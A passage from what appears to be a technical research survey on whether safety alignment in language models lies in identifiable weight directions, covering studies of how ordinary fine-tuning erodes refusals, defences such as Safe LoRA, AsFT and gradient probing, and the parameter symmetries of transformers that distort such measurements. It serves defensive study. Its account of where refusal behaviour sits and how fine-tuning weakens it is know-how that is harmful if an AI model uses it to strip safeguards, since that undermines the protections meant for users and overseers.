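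Ruscio and Thompson compared 14 aligned models with their base versions. They took the share of each update's squared length in the 50 directions along which activations vary most, and divided it by the share expected for a random update. For the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly attention links each pair of tokens, the ratio averaged 2.08 and ranged from 1.22 to 3.14. The updates therefore favor these directions but lie mostly outside them, since at a width of 4,096 a ratio of 2 is only 2.4% of the squared length.

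Their controls on Pythia-410M, another small open model, show that alignment isn't needed to produce the tilt. The ratio was 3.30 for the last stretch of ordinary pretraining. They also trained three copies of the model for 128 steps each from a common starting point. The ratio was 6.9 for the copy trained further on plain text, 3.5 for the one fine-tuned on example answers and 3.7 for the one trained with DPO. The plain-text figure may be inflated, because Ruscio and Thompson used the same text to find the dominant activation directions.

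They then shuffled the tokens, pairing each upstream gradient with the activation of a different token. The ratio for the raw gradient barely changed, from 10.0 to 9.8 for plain text and from 7.6 to 7.9 for the other two objectives. The activations alone therefore determine the concentration, and the match between an input and its error signal contributes almost nothing. Adam, the standard optimiser, has a larger effect. It rescales the step for each weight separately, which cut the ratio from 7.6 to 3.1 in the two fine-tuning runs. The geometry of a weight difference therefore depends partly on the choice of optimiser.

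The chance level assumes that all directions are equally likely, but any two updates to the same model can exceed it if they share an uneven set of activations. Overlap above chance then doesn't show that the two tasks have anything in common. This explanation may not cover everything Ponkshe and colleagues measured. Their text refers to right singular vectors, which are input directions, but their formulas use the left ones, which are output directions. If their code follows the formulas, upstream gradients would have to account for much of the overlap. Ruscio and Thompson found that these gradients were concentrated too, with 50 directions holding between 41% and 59% of their variance in OLMo-2-1B under all three objectives.

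### Small directions can still control behaviour

A direction can hold little of an update's energy and still have a strong, specific effect. Ruscio and Thompson showed this with a rank-one edit,

W ← W − ½u(uᵀW),

which halves whatever a matrix writes along the direction u. They built u from the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for each token, by averaging its rows for target words such as capital cities and chemical elements. When they edited the output matrices in every layer, the probability of the target words fell by a factor of roughly 7 to 17 in six of eight aligned models. OLMo-2-7B hardly responded.

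On Pythia-410M, the targeted edit lowered the log-probability of the target words by about 4, while control edits of matched size along random directions lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average. Random edits restricted to the 50 directions that least affect token scores lowered it by 0.04 to 0.15 on average, although single draws reached 1.0. The part of u inside the 50 directions that most affect token scores had the larger effect, but it doubled or tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The part outside those directions lowered the log-probability by 1.3 to 1.5 without measurably raising perplexity.

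In this case the cleanest control over naming capitals and elements lay outside the leading subspace. The same could be true of refusing harmful requests. If so, a search through the leading directions of an alignment update would miss that control.

### Gradients that pull towards harm

Unlike subspace overlaps, gradients keep the sign of a direction. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to study why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. It defines a safety loss as the loss on safe answers minus the loss on harmful answers to the same requests. The harmful-critical direction is the one that increases this loss fastest, and the useful-critical direction is the one that most reduces the loss on the user's task.

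When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the cosine between the two directions was above 0.3 across many layers and epochs. This is far above the chance level, which is about 0.0002 for a single large matrix. The loss on harmful answers also fell during training, although the training data contained none. A plausible reason is that Alpaca's answers comply with every request, so training on them favours complying over refusing.

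*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no such conflict for harmless data. The cosine between the user-task and alignment gradients, which is negative when they conflict, was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. On this scale, the result from Wu and colleagues would be below −0.3 for harmless data alone.

The two teams measured different things. Yi and colleagues' default task is labelling the sentiment of film reviews, which involves little open-ended compliance. Their alignment gradient also lacks the term for harmful answers, which may be the part that resembles ordinary instruction-following. The degree to which useful and harmful learning move the weights in similar directions therefore seems to depend on the task and on how safety is defined.

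### What a defence needs

The results from Ponkshe and colleagues are strong evidence against the idea that the leading singular directions of an alignment update encode safety and little else, so that a projection can filter out harm and spare useful skills. The title of their paper is broader than these results. They tested subspaces ranked by the size of a weight change, with mathematics as the useful skill, and other ways of choosing a subspace might still isolate safety.

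*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ranked directions by their effect on a layer's outputs, set aside those that mattered for general ability, and isolated about 2.5% of ranks that mattered mainly for safety. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace based on activations and restricts updates to input directions that harmful prompts hardly use, so the layer's outputs on those prompts stay nearly the same. This can work even if safety has no directions of its own in any weight difference, as long as harmful prompts leave enough of the input space unused.

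*LSSF* contradicts Ponkshe and colleagues, describing a low-rank safety subspace that is stable during fine-tuning and isolated from general capabilities. The method in *LoX* (2025) strengthens the smallest set of leading directions in the alignment update that is enough to restore the aligned model's safety. This relies on a weaker property than isolation, since other skills may also depend on those directions.

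Defenders can also reply that a penalty may help without isolating safety. Wu and colleagues start from the premise that useful and harmful learning are entangled, and still obtain a working defence:

1. At each training step, they compute a small harmful change to the weights from 50 pairs of safe and harmful answers.
2. They find a small addition to the activations in layers 11 to 20 that makes this harmful change worse for the user's task.
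3. They compute the real weight update with the addition in place, so that training has less reason to move towards harm.

Averaged over three models, the share of unsafe answers was 32.5% before fine-tuning, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1% with this method. Similarity to the reference answers was about the same with this method (0.519) as without it (0.516).

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, remove only the part of each gradient that conflicts with a low-rank safety subspace. They report nearly full recovery of safety with task performance intact. This result is compatible with the failure of orthogonal projection, because their method removes only movement against safety at each training step, while orthogonal projection removes movement both ways along a direction after training.

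AsFT could be defended on the same grounds. On GSM8K, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports an average harmful score across three models of 45.3% for ordinary LoRA and 8.8% for AsFT, with slightly higher accuracy for AsFT. Its Llama-2 entries match those in the AsFT paper, so this may not be an independent replication. Either way, the scores support the penalty as a training method but don't show whether it works because of the alignment direction.

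A direction can be causally important without being specific to safety. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) reports that blocking movement along one activation direction, defined by the model's training history, cut harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss in task performance. Its authors explicitly decline to call it the unique safety direction.

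## Which changes to a transformer's weights leave its behaviour unchanged?

Safe LoRA, AsFT and the tests by Ponkshe and colleagues all use the weights as developers published them. The architecture determines which other weight settings compute the same function. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and mathematicians have worked out most of the symmetries of that architecture.

A transformer keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-2 7B. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its result to it. An embedding matrix turns the tokens into the initial vectors, and an unembedding matrix turns the final vectors into token scores.

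Most of the symmetries apply a transformation M to one weight matrix and cancel it by applying M⁻¹ to a later one. The operations between the two matrices determine which M will work. In the formulas below, vectors are columns and an arrow points from the old weights to the new.

### Hidden units of the MLP

The simplest MLP computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each entry separately. A hidden unit is a row of W₁ together with the matching column of W₂. For any permutation matrix P, which reorders entries, the symmetry is

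W₁ → PW₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ.

Because σ treats all entries alike, W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

Some choices of σ permit more. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. If D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, then

W₁ → DW₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹

changes nothing, since W₂D⁻¹ReLU(DW₁x) = W₂D⁻¹D·ReLU(W₁x). Most current language models use smoother functions, for which this fails. Llama uses SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and SiLU(2) is 1.76, while twice SiLU(1) is 1.46.

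Llama's MLP is also gated. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives its formula, which in column form is

W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_up has no nonlinear function around it, so any diagonal D with non-zero entries, negative ones included, gives a symmetry:

W_up → DW_up, W_down → W_down D⁻¹.

The up-down rescaling leaves the output unchanged because D factors out of the entrywise product and cancels D⁻¹. Permutations still work if they also reorder the rows of W_gate. Transformations that mix hidden units do not, because the entrywise product acts on each unit separately. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) shows the practical effect of this limit. It uses symmetries to prepare models for quantization, which stores numbers with very few bits. The up-down rescaling can be merged into the weights without adding computation,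 but a transformation that mixes the hidden units needs extra computation each time the model runs.

### Attention heads

An attention block has several heads. In each head, the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V turn a token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value, each with d_h entries (128 in Llama-2 7B). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, and W_O maps the average back to the residual stream.

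The block adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is arbitrary. For any reordering π of the heads,

(W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O) of head i → (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O) of head π(i),

which, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes, only reorders the terms of a sum.

Between W_V and W_O there is nothing but an average over tokens. Any invertible matrix T therefore gives a symmetry:

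W_V → TW_V, W_O → W_O T⁻¹.

If aₙ is the attention weight on token n, then W_O T⁻¹ Σ aₙTW_V xₙ = W_O Σ aₙW_V xₙ, because each aₙ is a single number, so T can be moved outside the sum, where it cancels with T⁻¹.

Queries and keys meet only in their dot product. For any invertible S, writing S⁻ᵀ for the transpose of its inverse, the symmetry is

W_Q → S⁻ᵀW_Q, W_K → SW_K.

The new score is (S⁻ᵀq)·(Sk) = qᵀS⁻¹Sk = q·k, as before.

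### Rotary encoding and shared heads

The query-key symmetry is much smaller in most current models because of how they record word order. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score becomes qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

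After the transformation above, the score would be qᵀS⁻¹RSk. This equals qᵀRk for all queries and keys only if SR = RS at every distance. Since the pairs turn at different speeds, S cannot mix them. Within each pair, S must be a rotation combined with a rescaling, which is a 2 × 2 block with rows (a, −b) and (b, a). S therefore has two free numbers per pair, or 128 for a head of Llama-2 7B, compared with 16,384 if it were unrestricted.

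Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that if two RoPE attention layers compute the same function, one can be turned into the other using only a reordering of heads, value-output matrices T and these restricted matrices S. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads compute the same scores, which is true of almost all weight settings. The older sinusoidal encoding adds a position vector to the input and preserves the full query-key symmetry.

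According to van Breugel and colleagues, two earlier quantization methods, OmniQuant and OSTQuant, rescale single query and key entries in ways that do not carry over to models with RoPE. Van Breugel and colleagues' own theorem is also slightly too broad, because it admits any orthogonal 2 × 2 block, including reflections. Reflecting a pair reverses the direction in which RoPE turns it and so changes the score. They also note an exception for models that normalise queries and keys before applying RoPE. If that normalisation multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, the rotations inside S no longer commute with it.

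Many newer models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. The query heads in a group must then all use the same S because they share keys, and their output matrices must all use the same T⁻¹ because they share values. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, proved that without RoPE, one pair (S, T) per group accounts for every equivalent weight setting near a typical one. Reordering is also more limited, because query heads can swap places within a group, and whole groups can swap places, but a query head can't move to another group on its own.

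### Rotations of the residual stream

All blocks share the residual stream, so changing its coordinates means changing every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. To turn each stream vector x into Mx, for some invertible matrix M, we multiply the matrices that write to the stream (the embedding, W_O and W_down) by M on the left, and those that read from it (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate, W_up and the unembedding) by M⁻¹ on the right.

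The residual connection, which adds a block's output F to the stream x, works with any such M as long as M is the same throughout the model, because Mx + MF = M(x + F). *SliceGPT* (2024), which compresses models by deleting rows and columns, uses a different rotation for each block, so it has to insert a matrix into every residual connection to convert between them.

Normalisation is more restrictive. RMSNorm, the version in Llama, divides a vector by its root mean square, which is its length divided by √d for a vector of d entries. An orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation or reflection, doesn't change lengths, so RMSNorm(Qx) = Q·RMSNorm(x). Writing W_in for any matrix that reads from the stream and W_out for any that writes to it, the symmetry is

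W_in → W_in Qᵀ, W_out → QW_out,

and the check is that W_in QᵀRMSNorm(Qx) = W_in QᵀQ·RMSNorm(x) = W_in RMSNorm(x).

A general M fails because it stretches some vectors more than others. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. If M doubles the first coordinate, they become (6, 4), of length 7.21, and (8, 3), of length 8.54. If we normalise these and then apply M⁻¹, the first vector comes out at 69% of its correct length and the second at 59%. The error depends on the vector's direction, so no fixed matrix can correct it for every token. For this reason, *DOTResize* (2025), which merges neurons using general invertible matrices, splits each matrix into an orthogonal factor, which can pass through RMSNorm, and a remainder, which it routes elsewhere.

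In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned gain. A rotation mixes entries that have different gains, so the gains must first be folded into the weights that read the normalised vector. If the diagonal matrix G holds the gains, replacing W_in with W_in G and setting every gain to one leaves the output unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024) folds the gains in this way before it rotates a model to remove the extreme values that make quantization inaccurate. Folding is one case of a further symmetry, in which any factor can move between a gain and the matching column of every matrix that reads that normalised vector. The transformation that Sweeney tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B needs no folding, because reordering coordinates and flipping their signs never mixes two gains.

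Some models use a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Folding the final gains into the unembedding makes it differ from the embedding, so the rotated model no longer fits the original single-matrix format.

GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before dividing. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) expresses it through RMSNorm. Apart from a constant that depends on how one defines RMSNorm,

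LayerNorm(x) = G·RMSNorm(Cx) + β, with C = I − (1/d)**11**ᵀ,

where **1** is the vector of all ones, β is a learned offset and C subtracts the mean. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, centring singles out the all-ones direction. The vector (1, 1), for example, becomes zero when centred. Rotated by 45 degrees it is (0, 1.41), which becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Only rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones direction in place pass through LayerNorm.

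Engineers can avoid this restriction by moving C into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm and allows every rotation. But the converted model has a different architecture, so the conversion is a reparametrization, not a symmetry. Tran and colleagues likewise describe the residual rotation as strictly valid only for RMSNorm networks.

### Output scores and LoRA factors

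The model's last step applies a softmax to the token scores, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can therefore add any vector c to every row of the unembedding U:

U → U + **1**cᵀ.

Adding the same vector c to every token's unembedding vector leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. For a final vector x, every score rises by c·x, and the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Zhao and colleagues include this translation in their survey.

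Doubling B and halving A in a LoRA adapter is one case of a wider symmetry. For any invertible r × r matrix H,

B → BH, A → H⁻¹A,

and BHH⁻¹A = BA. With rank 8, this makes 64 of the numbers trained for each matrix redundant. The product BA, which is the actual weight difference, doesn't change at all. Only comparisons between separate A or B factors are affected, such as the cosine between the A matrices of two adapters.

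### Changes that are invisible only on the data

Every symmetry so far holds for all inputs. Zhao and colleagues also describe data-dependent symmetries, which preserve outputs on a particular batch of inputs, and distribution symmetries, which preserve only an average over inputs. For example, if every vector that reaches a matrix during testing is a multiple of (1, 0), we could replace the matrix's second column with anything without changing the test outputs. Similarly, if a ReLU unit stays at zero on every test input, we could change its outgoing weights freely.

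A weight change that preserves behaviour only on a test set of ordinary prompts can't count as harmless in a study of safety. The original and changed models may still differ on harmful requests, if those requests produce activations in directions where the test prompts produced none.

### Is the list complete?

The known symmetries of a single attention layer are largely the only ones. Proofs by Tran and colleagues and by Nguyen and Montúfar support this, and *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* proves that typical multi-head attention without RoPE has no symmetries beyond the head reorderings and the matrices S and T.

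In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) make the stronger claim that the symmetry group of a whole model, including Llama and Qwen models, is the product of separate groups for each layer. "Gauge" is a physics term for redundancy in a description, and van Nierop (2024) had already applied it to transformers in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*. Wang and Wang checked their transformations on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Valid transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision, and invalid ones caused large errors.

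However, a product of separate symmetry groups for each layer can't include all of Llama's symmetries, because a residual rotation has to change all the layers together. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, a companion paper by Wang and Wang (2026), describes the result more narrowly, as a complete account of the head-wise symmetries of attention. Tran and colleagues (2026) knew of no complete characterisation across the layers of a deep model. Individual weight settings can also have extra symmetries, as with the inactive ReLU unit. The known symmetries therefore give a lower bound on the number of weight settings that produce the same behaviour.

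### Redundant dimensions in Llama-2 7B

Each continuous symmetry gives directions in which the weights can move without changing the function the model computes. Llama-2 7B, the model in many of the safety experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 11,008 hidden units per MLP and 65 RMSNorms. Each query head has its own key and value heads, and the embedding and unembedding are separate matrices.

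| Symmetry | Calculation | Redundant dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Value-output matrices | 32 × 32 × 128² | 16,777,216 |
| Residual rotation | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 | 8,386,560 |
| Up-down rescaling | 32 × 11,008 | 352,256 |
| Normalisation gains | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 |
| Query-key matrices under RoPE | 32 × 32 × 128 | 131,072 |
| Unembedding translation | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 25,917,440 |

The rotation entry counts one angle for each pair of axes. Without RoPE, the query-key matrices would contribute as much as the value-output matrices. With eight value heads per layer, as in Llama-3 8B, the value-output entry would fall to about 4.2 million.

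The total is about 0.38% of the model's 6.74 billion weights. Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters, or about 1%. Their count matches 12 layers of 12 heads, with two free 64 by 64 matrices per head, and leaves out the residual stream.

These percentages are a poor guide to how far a symmetry can move a model's weights. A rescaling factor has no upper limit, so even one redundant dimension contains equivalent models whose weights are arbitrarily far apart.

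### Which symmetries are isometries

If we apply a symmetry to every checkpoint in a comparison, it preserves Euclidean cosines if it is an isometry and can change them otherwise. Orthogonal matrices, which include permutations, are isometries. The Frobenius inner product of QX and QY is the trace of XᵀQᵀQY, which equals the inner product of X and Y because QᵀQ is the identity. Rescalings are not isometries, since multiplying one weight by 10 and dividing another by 10 turns the difference (1, 1), of length 1.41, into (10, 0.1), of length 10.

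Invertible matrices also stretch space unless they are orthogonal. The residual rotation is an isometry only after the gains are folded in, and folding them in rescales the weights. The unembedding translation counts as an isometry because it adds the same amount to every checkpoint, so the differences between checkpoints don't change.

| Component | Group | Continuous? | Isometry? |
|---|---|---|---|
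| MLP hidden units | Permutations | No | Yes |
| ReLU units | Positive rescalings, one per unit | Yes | No |
| Up and down projections of a gated MLP | Non-zero rescalings, one per unit | Yes | No, except sign flips |
| Attention heads | Permutations that keep query groups together | No | Yes |
| Value and output projections | Invertible d_h × d_h matrices, one per value head | Yes | Only the orthogonal ones |
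| Query and key projections, no RoPE | Invertible d_h × d_h matrices, one per key head | Yes | Only the orthogonal ones |
| Query and key projections, with RoPE | Scaled 2 × 2 rotations, one per pair of entries | Yes | Only the unscaled rotations |
| Normalisation gains and the matrices that read them | Non-zero rescalings, one per entry | Yes | No, except sign flips |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | Orthogonal d × d matrices | Yes | Yes |
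| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains folded in | Orthogonal d × d matrices that keep the all-ones direction | Yes | Yes |
| Unembedding | Translations by one vector shared across rows | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA factors | Invertible r × r matrices | Yes | Only the orthogonal ones; the product BA never changes |

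## What do symmetries do to angles, projections and singular subspaces?

A study of safety directions usually compares three checkpoints: a base model, its aligned version and a fine-tuned copy. A symmetry's effect on that comparison depends first on whether it acts on all three in the same way. Reordering the hidden units identically in all three leaves the angles between their weight differences unchanged, but reordering them in only one makes the differences useless. Symmetries that stretch some weights and shrink others can change the angles even when they act on every checkpoint alike.

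### The same transformation for every checkpoint

Nearly all the known symmetries of a transformer multiply the list of weights by some matrix M. Two weight differences a and h then become Ma and Mh, and their dot product becomes

(Ma)·(Mh) = aᵀMᵀMh.

Rewriting every checkpoint with M is equivalent to leaving the weights alone and replacing the Euclidean metric with MᵀM. If MᵀM is the identity, M is an isometry and preserves every dot product. If MᵀM is a multiple of the identity, M scales all lengths by the same factor and preserves cosines. Any other M changes the cosine between some pair of vectors.

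A network with four weights is enough to show the effect. It has two outputs, p·x₁ and q·x₂, where p = w₁w₂ and q = u₁u₂. All four weights start at 1. Let two weight differences be a = (1, 0, 1, 0) and h = (1, 0, −1, 0), with coordinates in the order (w₁, w₂, u₁, u₂). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are orthogonal. Now replace w₁ by 3w₁ and w₂ by w₂/3 in every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Original weights | Rescaled weights | p | q |
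|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (3, 1/3, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Start plus a | (2, 1, 2, 1) | (6, 1/3, 2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Start plus h | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (6, 1/3, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Every checkpoint computes the same function as before, but the differences are now (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 0.8. If we replace 3 with a general factor c, the cosine is (c² − 1)/(c² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1. The Fisher cosine is zero in both versions if the two inputs are equally large on average.

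The original cosine was zero only because two contributions cancelled. Both differences raise w₁ but move u₁ in opposite directions, and the rescaling multiplies the weight of the first contribution by nine. In a large model, the overall cosine is also a weighted sum of the cosines in its separate parts, with weights that add up to at most one. If the overall cosine is near zero because parts with positive cosines offset parts with negative ones, rescaling can move it far from zero, but if the cosine is near zero in every part, multiplying whole parts by different numbers can't make the overall cosine large.

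### How far a cosine could move in Llama-2 7B

In a gated MLP, the parts that can be rescaled separately are the rows of W_up and the columns of W_down, each with 4,096 entries. Within one such part, the absolute cosine between two unrelated updates is typically about 0.012. Llama-2 7B has roughly 700,000 of these parts, and the largest absolute cosine among them would be about 0.08 by chance. An extreme rescaling could make that part dominate the whole-model cosine, so this symmetry can raise the absolute cosine between unrelated updates to roughly 0.08 at most.

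The value-output symmetry allows more, because it can stretch any combination of the 128 entries in a head's value vector. Let A and H be the changes that two training runs make to one head's value matrix, each of size 128 by 4,096. Stretching the value space far enough along a unit vector t makes the cosine between A and H approach the cosine between tᵀA and tᵀH. If A and H contain independent random numbers, the largest cosine achievable this way is about √(2 × 128/4,096), or 0.25, according to random matrix theory.

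In the released coordinates, two such updates to the whole model would have a cosine of around 0.00001. Raising it to the full 0.25 takes an enormous stretch. If both updates change every weight by a similar amount, however, stretching the best direction in each of the model's 1,024 heads by a factor of 40 gets halfway, to a cosine of about 0.125. An analyst needs to know both updates to choose these directions. A rescaling chosen without knowing the updates would usually leave two unrelated updates nearly orthogonal.

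### Different transformations for different checkpoints

Reparametrizing only one of two checkpoints can ruin the comparison between them, even if the reparametrization is an isometry. Suppose fine-tuning changed a weight matrix by 1% of its Frobenius norm, and someone then shuffled the hidden units of the fine-tuned copy. If the matrix's rows are nearly orthogonal, as random rows would be, the shuffle alone adds a difference of about √2 times the matrix's norm, which is about 141 times the change from training.

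Rewriting a model's weights in an equivalent form can also produce an apparent alignment direction without any training. In the small network, the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 1/3, 1, 1) define the same model. Their difference, (2, −2/3, 0, 0), has a cosine of 0.67 with a.

The alignment direction a and the harmful direction h are especially vulnerable because the aligned model is the end of the first and the start of the second. If a rewriting adds a vector s to the aligned model alone, the directions become a + s and h − s. When s is much longer than both a and h, the cosine between the new directions approaches −1, so harmful training would seem to reverse alignment almost exactly. With the shuffle above and two updates of 1% each, the cosine would be within 0.0001 of −1, whatever the training had done.

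Nobody would make this mistake knowingly, and ordinary fine-tuning keeps the units in their original order. But some conversions affect checkpoints differently. For example, folding the normalisation gains into the weights scales each checkpoint's weights by its own gains, which training may have changed.

### Projections and tolerated steps

A projection depends on dot products, so it changes with the cosine. In the small network's original coordinates, the projection of h onto a is zero, so a defence that keeps only the projection would delete the user's update and leave p = q = 1. In the rescaled coordinates, the projection is 0.8 times the alignment direction, and the same defence gives p = q = 1.8. The user's training would have raised p to 2 and lowered q to 0, so here the defence raises q when training would have lowered it. A penalty on the orthogonal part, like the one in AsFT, would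 apply to all of the update's squared length in the original coordinates and to 36% of it in the rescaled ones.

Tolerated steps, by contrast, change because a joint rewriting changes the length of a weight difference. In the AAAI version of their paper, Yang and colleagues divide each direction by its length before they measure the tolerated step. If a model stays safe up to t times a weight difference d, its tolerated step is therefore t‖d‖. After a joint rewriting, t is the same but the tolerated step is t‖Md‖. If the small network tolerates a change of 0.1 in w₁ alone or in u₁ alone, the rescaled version tolerates 0.3 and 0.1, so a round basin becomes three times as long in one direction as in the other.

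Scaling each layer's part of a direction to the length of that layer's weights, as the basin plots do, corrects for part of this. If a symmetry multiplies a whole layer by one number, the direction scales with the layer and the measured step stays the same. The correction doesn't work for a symmetry that scales hidden units by different factors. Suppose a layer has two rows of equal length, alignment changed only the first, and harmful training changed only the second. Tripling the first row, with a compensating change in the next layer, triples the ratio of the tolerated step along the alignment direction to the tolerated step along the harmful one.

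Random directions have a similar problem. An analyst draws them afresh in whatever coordinates the model has, so they don't transform with the weights. In the small network, adding 0.05 to w₂ changes p by 0.05 in the original version and by 0.15 in the rescaled one. The change in output from a random step of fixed size can grow without limit as the rescaling factor increases.

### Singular vectors on each side of a matrix

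A symmetry acts on the output side of a weight matrix, the input side or both, and turns a change ΔW into LΔWR. If L and R are both orthogonal, the singular values stay the same and the singular vectors transform with the coordinates. The energy-kept ratio and the subspace overlap used by Ponkshe and colleagues are then also unchanged, provided the same L and R are applied to every checkpoint.

Symmetries can only rotate or reflect the side of a matrix that connects to the residual stream, because normalisation rules out stretching there. They can often stretch the other side, which connects to the hidden units of an MLP or the internal space of an attention head. The input-side entries below assume that the normalisation gains are folded into the weights and set to one; otherwise, rescaling the gains can stretch the input side too.

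| Matrix | Output side (left singular vectors) | Input side (right singular vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key, with RoPE | Exposed to rescaling of each pair of entries | Protected |
| Value | Exposed to any invertible matrix in each head | Protected |
| Attention output | Protected | Exposed to any invertible matrix in each head |
| MLP gate | Protected, since only reordering is possible | Protected |
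| MLP up | Exposed to rescaling of each unit | Protected |
| MLP down | Protected | Exposed to rescaling of each unit |

Protection on one side is only partial, because a stretch on the other side can reorder the singular vectors. Suppose an MLP has two hidden units and two outputs, alignment changed its down matrix by rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and a later update changed it by rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). The leading output direction of the alignment change is the first axis, which holds 10% of the later update's energy. If we triple the first unit's up weights and divide its down weights by 3, the two changes become (2/3, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 0), (0, 3). The leading direction is then the second axis, which holds 98.8% of the later update's energy. The output axes did not move, but the rescaling changed which axis counts as the alignment subspace, so an update that seemed to lie mostly outside that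 subspace now lies almost entirely inside it.

A stretch on the input side cannot change the span of all the output directions with non-zero singular values. This matters little for a full-rank update, whose span is the whole space. For a rank-8 LoRA update to the attention output or MLP down matrix, the span is a specific eight-dimensional subspace that does not change under any such stretch. The MLP gate is the only matrix inside the blocks whose leading subspaces are protected on both the input and output sides.

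Comparing products of matrices removes some of the ambiguity. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose working with W_O W_V, the product through which a head's values reach the residual stream, and with W_QᵀW_K, which determines its scores. The value-output symmetry cancels in the first product. Likewise, in the small network, the two changes alter (p, q) by (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal whatever the factor c. François and Ravera note that positional encodings such as RoPE alter the query-key case, where one fixed product no longer describes the score at every distance. Their proposal is mathematical, and they ran no experiments on trained models.

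### LoRA factors and their product

LoRA adds an ambiguity of its own, since different factors B and A can have the same product BA. For example, if a rank-2 adapter has orthogonal rows in A, swapping those rows and the matching columns of B gives a new A whose cosine with the original is 0. Flipping the signs of both factors instead gives a cosine of −1. Both changes leave BA the same, so the cosine between the original and new products is 1.

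A cosine between the factors of two LoRA adapters means little unless something aligns their internal coordinates, such as starting A from the same values in both. The product BA avoids this problem, but it is still subject to the symmetries of the weight matrix that LoRA adds it to.

The distinction matters for AsFT because Yang and colleagues say that their decomposition of updates corresponds to "the LoRA weights", which could mean the product BA or its factors. If they penalise the product, the penalty doesn't depend on how BA is factored. If they penalise the projection of B alone, doubling B and halving A would quadruple the penalty without changing the model.

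### Why straight lines bend

Linear symmetries map straight lines to straight lines, so the model halfway between two checkpoints stays halfway between them when the same symmetry is applied to both. A nonlinear reparametrization generally does not preserve straight lines or midpoints. If θ(t) = θ₀ + tΔ is a straight path and φ is the change of coordinates, the new path is φ(θ₀ + tΔ). Its derivative is J(θ(t))Δ, where J is the Jacobian of φ. If J(θ(t))Δ varies along the path, the new path changes direction or speed.

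Weight normalisation, a common training technique, stores a weight vector as a length and a direction. If two checkpoints have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their midpoint in ordinary coordinates is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. Averaging their lengths and angles separately gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. An analyst who adds half of the weight difference to one checkpoint would therefore get a different model in each coordinate system.

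Folding the gains has a similar effect when training has changed them. If a gain and a weight both rise from 1 to 3, their product rises from 1 to 9. Halfway along the path, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 without folding and (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 with it. If the gains are frozen, as in ordinary LoRA training, the path stays straight.

The conversion rules of Kristiadi and colleagues are exact only for infinitesimal steps, and the error grows with the square of the step. In logarithmic coordinates, a weight that grows by 1% moves by 0.00995 instead of the predicted 0.01, a negligible error, but a weight that doubles moves by 0.69 instead of the predicted 1. The rules therefore convert short updates more accurately than long ones under a smooth change of coordinates, but how short an update must be for the error to be small depends on how quickly the new coordinates curve.

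### The precedent from flat minima

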